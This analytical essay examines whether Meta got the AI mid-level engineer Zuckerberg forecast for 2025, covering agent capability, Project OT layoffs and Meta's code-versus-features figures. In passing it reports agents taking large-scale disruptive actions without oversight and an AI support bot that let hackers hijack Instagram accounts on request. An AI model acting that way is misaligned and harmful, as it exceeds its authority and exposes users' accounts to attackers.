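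Among the firms that Chen and Stratton studied, agents had no measurable effect on employment up to March 2026. The estimate for all staff rules out a fall of more than 2.9 percent. The estimate for engineers rules out only a fall of more than 13.8 percent, so one engineer in eight could have lost their job to AI without it showing up in the data. The lack of a clear effect is unsurprising, because the firms were finishing hardly any more software than before and couldn't have let many engineers go without finishing less. If firms clear the bottleneck in code review, they will be able to cut engineers without finishing less software, and the employment figures from before March 2026 will be a poor guide to whether they do.

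## Did Meta get its AI mid-level engineer?

In January 2025, Zuckerberg said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "probably in 2025" Meta and "the other companies that are basically working on this" would have an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" (Nolan, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg is building an AI engineer to help with coding tasks*). He expected it to be very expensive to run at first, and expected a lot of the code in Meta's apps to come from "AI engineers instead of people engineers" only "over time".

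Zuckerberg gave a date for when AI would be able to work as a mid-level engineer, but some outlets turned this into a forecast about jobs, as in TheCable's *AI will soon replace mid-level engineers at Meta, says Zuckerberg* and Wccftech's *Mark Zuckerberg Predicts AI Might Replace Mid-Level Engineers In 2025*. According to the transcript in Speak AI's *#2255*, he also said that AI would "augment the people working on it", and when Rogan asked about job losses, he said it was too early to know. He guessed that things would go as they had with farming, a comparison he seems to have meant as reassuring, though farming once employed most people and now employs about 2 percent.

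Zuckerberg gave investors a more careful version of his claim on 29 January 2025. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2025), he expected 2025 to be the year when "it becomes possible to build" an AI agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer". "Possible to build" is a weaker claim than "have", though "good" and "problem-solving" set a higher standard. Later in the call, he said he did not expect an AI engineer "that is extremely widely deployed, changing all of development" that year, and he expected the more dramatic change in 2026 and beyond. His forecast is therefore consistent with Meta still employing plenty of mid-level engineers at the end of 2025.

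At LlamaCon in April 2025, after Nadella had estimated the share of Microsoft's code written by AI, Zuckerberg said he had no comparable figure for Meta, according to GeekWire (2025). But he bet that within about a year "maybe half the development is going to be done by AI". The video transcript from The Manila Times shows that he was talking about the development of Llama, not all of Meta's software.

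He went further in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*. He said AI would write most of the code for Meta's coding and AI research agents within 12 to 18 months, so the title overstates his claim. He excluded autocomplete and described AI that takes a goal, runs tests, finds problems and writes better code than "the average very good person on the team already", which is well above a mid-level engineer.

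### Coding tasks and the whole job

Zuckerberg's January forecast combines several claims that need separate tests: that AI could do a mid-level engineer's coding tasks, that it could do the whole job, that Meta would use it, and that all this would happen in 2025. Because he qualified the forecast with "effectively" and "a sort of", it is hard to tell whether he meant the coding tasks or the whole job.

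A mid-level engineer at Meta ranks one step above a new graduate and one below a senior engineer. She takes on a feature or a fault, works out the requirements with colleagues, writes the code, gets it through review and handles problems after release. She also reviews other people's code and takes turns on call to respond when a system fails. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, Orosz argues that a healthy on-call schedule needs at least six engineers, and that teams depend on knowledge of their own systems, which they lose when people leave.

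This knowledge may matter more at Meta than elsewhere. In *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, Orosz (2026) repeats his 2022 finding that the company had "shockingly little automated testing and documentation" by the standards of big tech. If that was still true in 2025, a coding agent had less documentation to read and fewer tests to check its changes against, while a new engineer could ask a colleague how a system worked.

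Zuckerberg was roughly right about small coding tasks. By the end of 2025, several companies sold agents that could read a description of a bug, find the relevant files, write a fix and run the tests. But in March 2026, OpenAI's agents could still finish only one in four half-day research tasks without help, and Meta would be unlikely to keep an engineer who needed help that often. By October they could finish nearly half. OpenAI's research tasks are probably harder than much of the work on Facebook or Instagram, so agents may have done better on ordinary product code. Allowing for that, it seems fair to say that AI could code like a mid-level engineer in late 2026, less than a year later than Zuckerberg predicted.

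The agents that came closest were also mostly other companies' products. Zuckerberg's forecast allowed for this by including "the other companies". But Meta wanted to build its own agent, and on the January 2025 call he said that whichever company built one first would have a meaningful advantage. In July 2026, Meta told investors that its new model, Muse Spark 1.1, was "a strong agentic and coding model" (Meta, 2026). Orosz agrees that Muse Spark is capable but ranks it below the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

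AI did not do a mid-level engineer's whole job in 2025, and evidence from 2026 indicates that it still needs people for a good part of it. Even OpenAI's agents needed a person to step in on most of the longer tasks they completed. A mid-level engineer is supposed to know when to stop and ask, but an internal Meta post from April 2026 warned that agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute", according to TechSpot.

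### How much Meta used it

Meta's early agents did narrow work. LeadDev, a site for engineering managers, describes WhatsCode, an internal tool that proposes code changes to make WhatsApp's features comply with the company's privacy rules. Over 25 months it produced more than 3,000 accepted changes, or about 120 a month, which is very few for a company with thousands of engineers.

AI use had spread widely by the end of 2025. In January 2026 Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, said that output per engineer had risen 30 percent since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that "power users" had raised theirs by 80 percent in a year. Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports both figures, along with Zuckerberg's remark that single engineers were finishing "projects that used to require big teams", which is more than he had promised for 2025. But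 Li's figures come without a definition of output. If Meta counted code changes, useful software could have increased by much less than 30 percent.

The two April 2025 forecasts are harder to check, because Meta does not seem to have published the share of Llama code written by AI, and its newer models have a different name. The aggregator Particle News reported an internal target for 65 percent of engineers to write more than three quarters of their code with AI in the first half of 2026. If Meta met it and all engineers wrote equal amounts, at least 49 percent of the company's code would have been written with AI. That is close to Zuckerberg's "half", but it is based on a target, and code written "with AI" is a looser category than development "done by AI".

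### Project OT

Meta's leaders were by then planning for far more than a 30 percent gain. Katie Paul's *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, August 2026) revealed the plan, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 20 people. Zuckerberg and his senior executives drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, at a retreat at his Hawaii compound in January 2026. AI would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller groups of "talent-dense" staff would supervise it.

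The executives considered shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent through layoffs, transfers and unfilled positions. The changes would come in May and November. One human-resources executive expected layoffs at least as large as Meta's cuts of around 25 percent three years earlier. Under an internal "AI-Native Playbook", "pods" of three to five people, all with the title "builder", replaced teams of 10 to 20 specialists, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*. At least 11 units had adopted pods by June.

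After a 60 percent cut, four people would each have to do two and a half times as much to match the work of ten, a gain of 150 percent. Even the "power users" in Li's figures had managed only 80 percent.

Zuckerberg called off planning for a second wave of layoffs on the night of 19 May, hours before the first. The next day Meta laid off about 8,000 people, roughly 10 percent of its staff, and that week it moved 7,000 others into AI roles, Stan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months*. Zuckerberg then told employees that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year".

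Meta confirmed that Project OT existed and that its most drastic scenarios cut some teams by up to 60 percent. It said it had never planned to cut 60 percent of its whole workforce, that the scenarios included reassignments as well as layoffs, and that they left out several major units. "We didn't move forward with every scenario from the exercise," the company told Reuters, in a statement quoted in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*. Meta is right to correct anyone who read "60 percent" as a company-wide figure, and large companies do work through scenarios they never carry out. But Meta carried out the first wave, and the documents show dates for the second.

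Reuters could not establish why Zuckerberg changed his mind. Shanklin (2026), in *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, blames AI that "wasn't good enough", and Cornelißen says Meta spotted the problem in its own data. The best-known of those data come from an early June post by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, about two weeks after the decision. Zuckerberg may have seen similar numbers earlier, since infrastructure teams had reported "reliability warning signs" in March. He also faced a staff revolt. Employees had learned that Meta was recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and many believed they were training their replacements. In Meta's half-yearly survey, favorable sentiment fell from 74 to 55 percent.

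### More code, and how many more features?

Bosworth's post and other internal posts contain four figures, each a comparison with a year earlier:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or improved features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent resolving those incidents | +70% |

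Meta declined to comment on the incident figures.

Code changes rose 220 percent, to 3.2 times the earlier number, while the number of features users got rose 36 percent. Features per code change therefore fell by about 57 percent (1.36 ÷ 3.2 ≈ 0.43). Pass-through, the growth in features divided by the growth in code changes, was about 16 percent (36 ÷ 220). That is in line with pass-through at the firms in Chen and Stratton's study, where overloaded reviewers held up the extra code.

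The incident figures are less bad than they look. Incidents rose much more slowly than code changes, so there were 56 percent fewer per change, and incidents per feature rose by only 3 percent. The average time spent on each incident rose more, by 21 percent (1.7 ÷ 1.4). The effect on Meta's output depends on how much of their time engineers used to spend on incidents, which Meta hasn't published. If it was 5 percent, it is now 8.5 percent, and the increase would cancel only a small part of a 36 percent gain.

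A 36 percent increase in features is a large gain if it is real, over three times the productivity gain that Pichai claimed for Google in 2025. If all of it came from AI and the number of engineers had stayed the same, Meta could have produced the previous year's features with 26 percent fewer people (1 − 1/1.36). By the company's own logic, this would justify a big layoff, but one far smaller than 60 percent.

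Another possible reason for the gap between code and features is that the two figures cover different work. The 220 percent figure counts only changes to internal platforms and infrastructure, many of which would never reach users as a feature. In January 2025, Li told investors that Meta wanted its AI to start making its own code changes to keep tools up to date and clean up existing code. This kind of maintenance can add thousands of code changes without adding any features.

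The changes may also have become smaller. If the average change shrank by half, 3.2 times as many changes would contain only 1.6 times as much code, and pass-through would be 60 percent instead of 16. Agents can easily split a job into many small edits, and engineers with AI-use targets have a reason to let them.

Delay could also explain some of the gap. Features released in May may have been in development since the winter, before the number of code changes peaked. Testing is one cause of such delays, and faster coding lengthens the queue for it. Zuckerberg had told Patel a year earlier that Meta's advertising team already had more good ideas than it could test, because each test needs computing power and hundreds of thousands or even millions of users.

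Orosz reports that infrastructure and product teams lost a further 20 to 30 percent of their engineers to AI training work around the time of the layoffs, including people with critical knowledge of their systems. This upheaval could explain why incidents took longer to fix, but it can't explain why code changes more than tripled. It explains less of the shortfall in features, because the layoffs came only about two weeks before Bosworth's post, although the rumors and bad mood had begun in March.

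The published figures are not detailed enough to separate these causes. Doing so would require monthly data for the same teams, showing the size of each change, whether an agent wrote it and whether it was meant for users. The figures also don't show that AI-written code caused the extra incidents. In the most embarrassing one, in June, Meta's AI support bot let hackers take over Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to change the email address on an account. The bot had too much power over accounts, regardless of whether a person or an AI wrote its code.

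Meta has since used AI to address the quality problem. *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 29 October 2026) describes the full-scale use of "just-in-time" tests, in which language models help to catch faults before a code change enters the repository. Because Meta has so few automated tests, this may help it more than another increase in code would.

Zuckerberg told employees in July 2026 that agents had not "accelerated" as quickly as he had expected. He allowed another three to six months for the agents to deliver more, which means by January 2027 at the latest.
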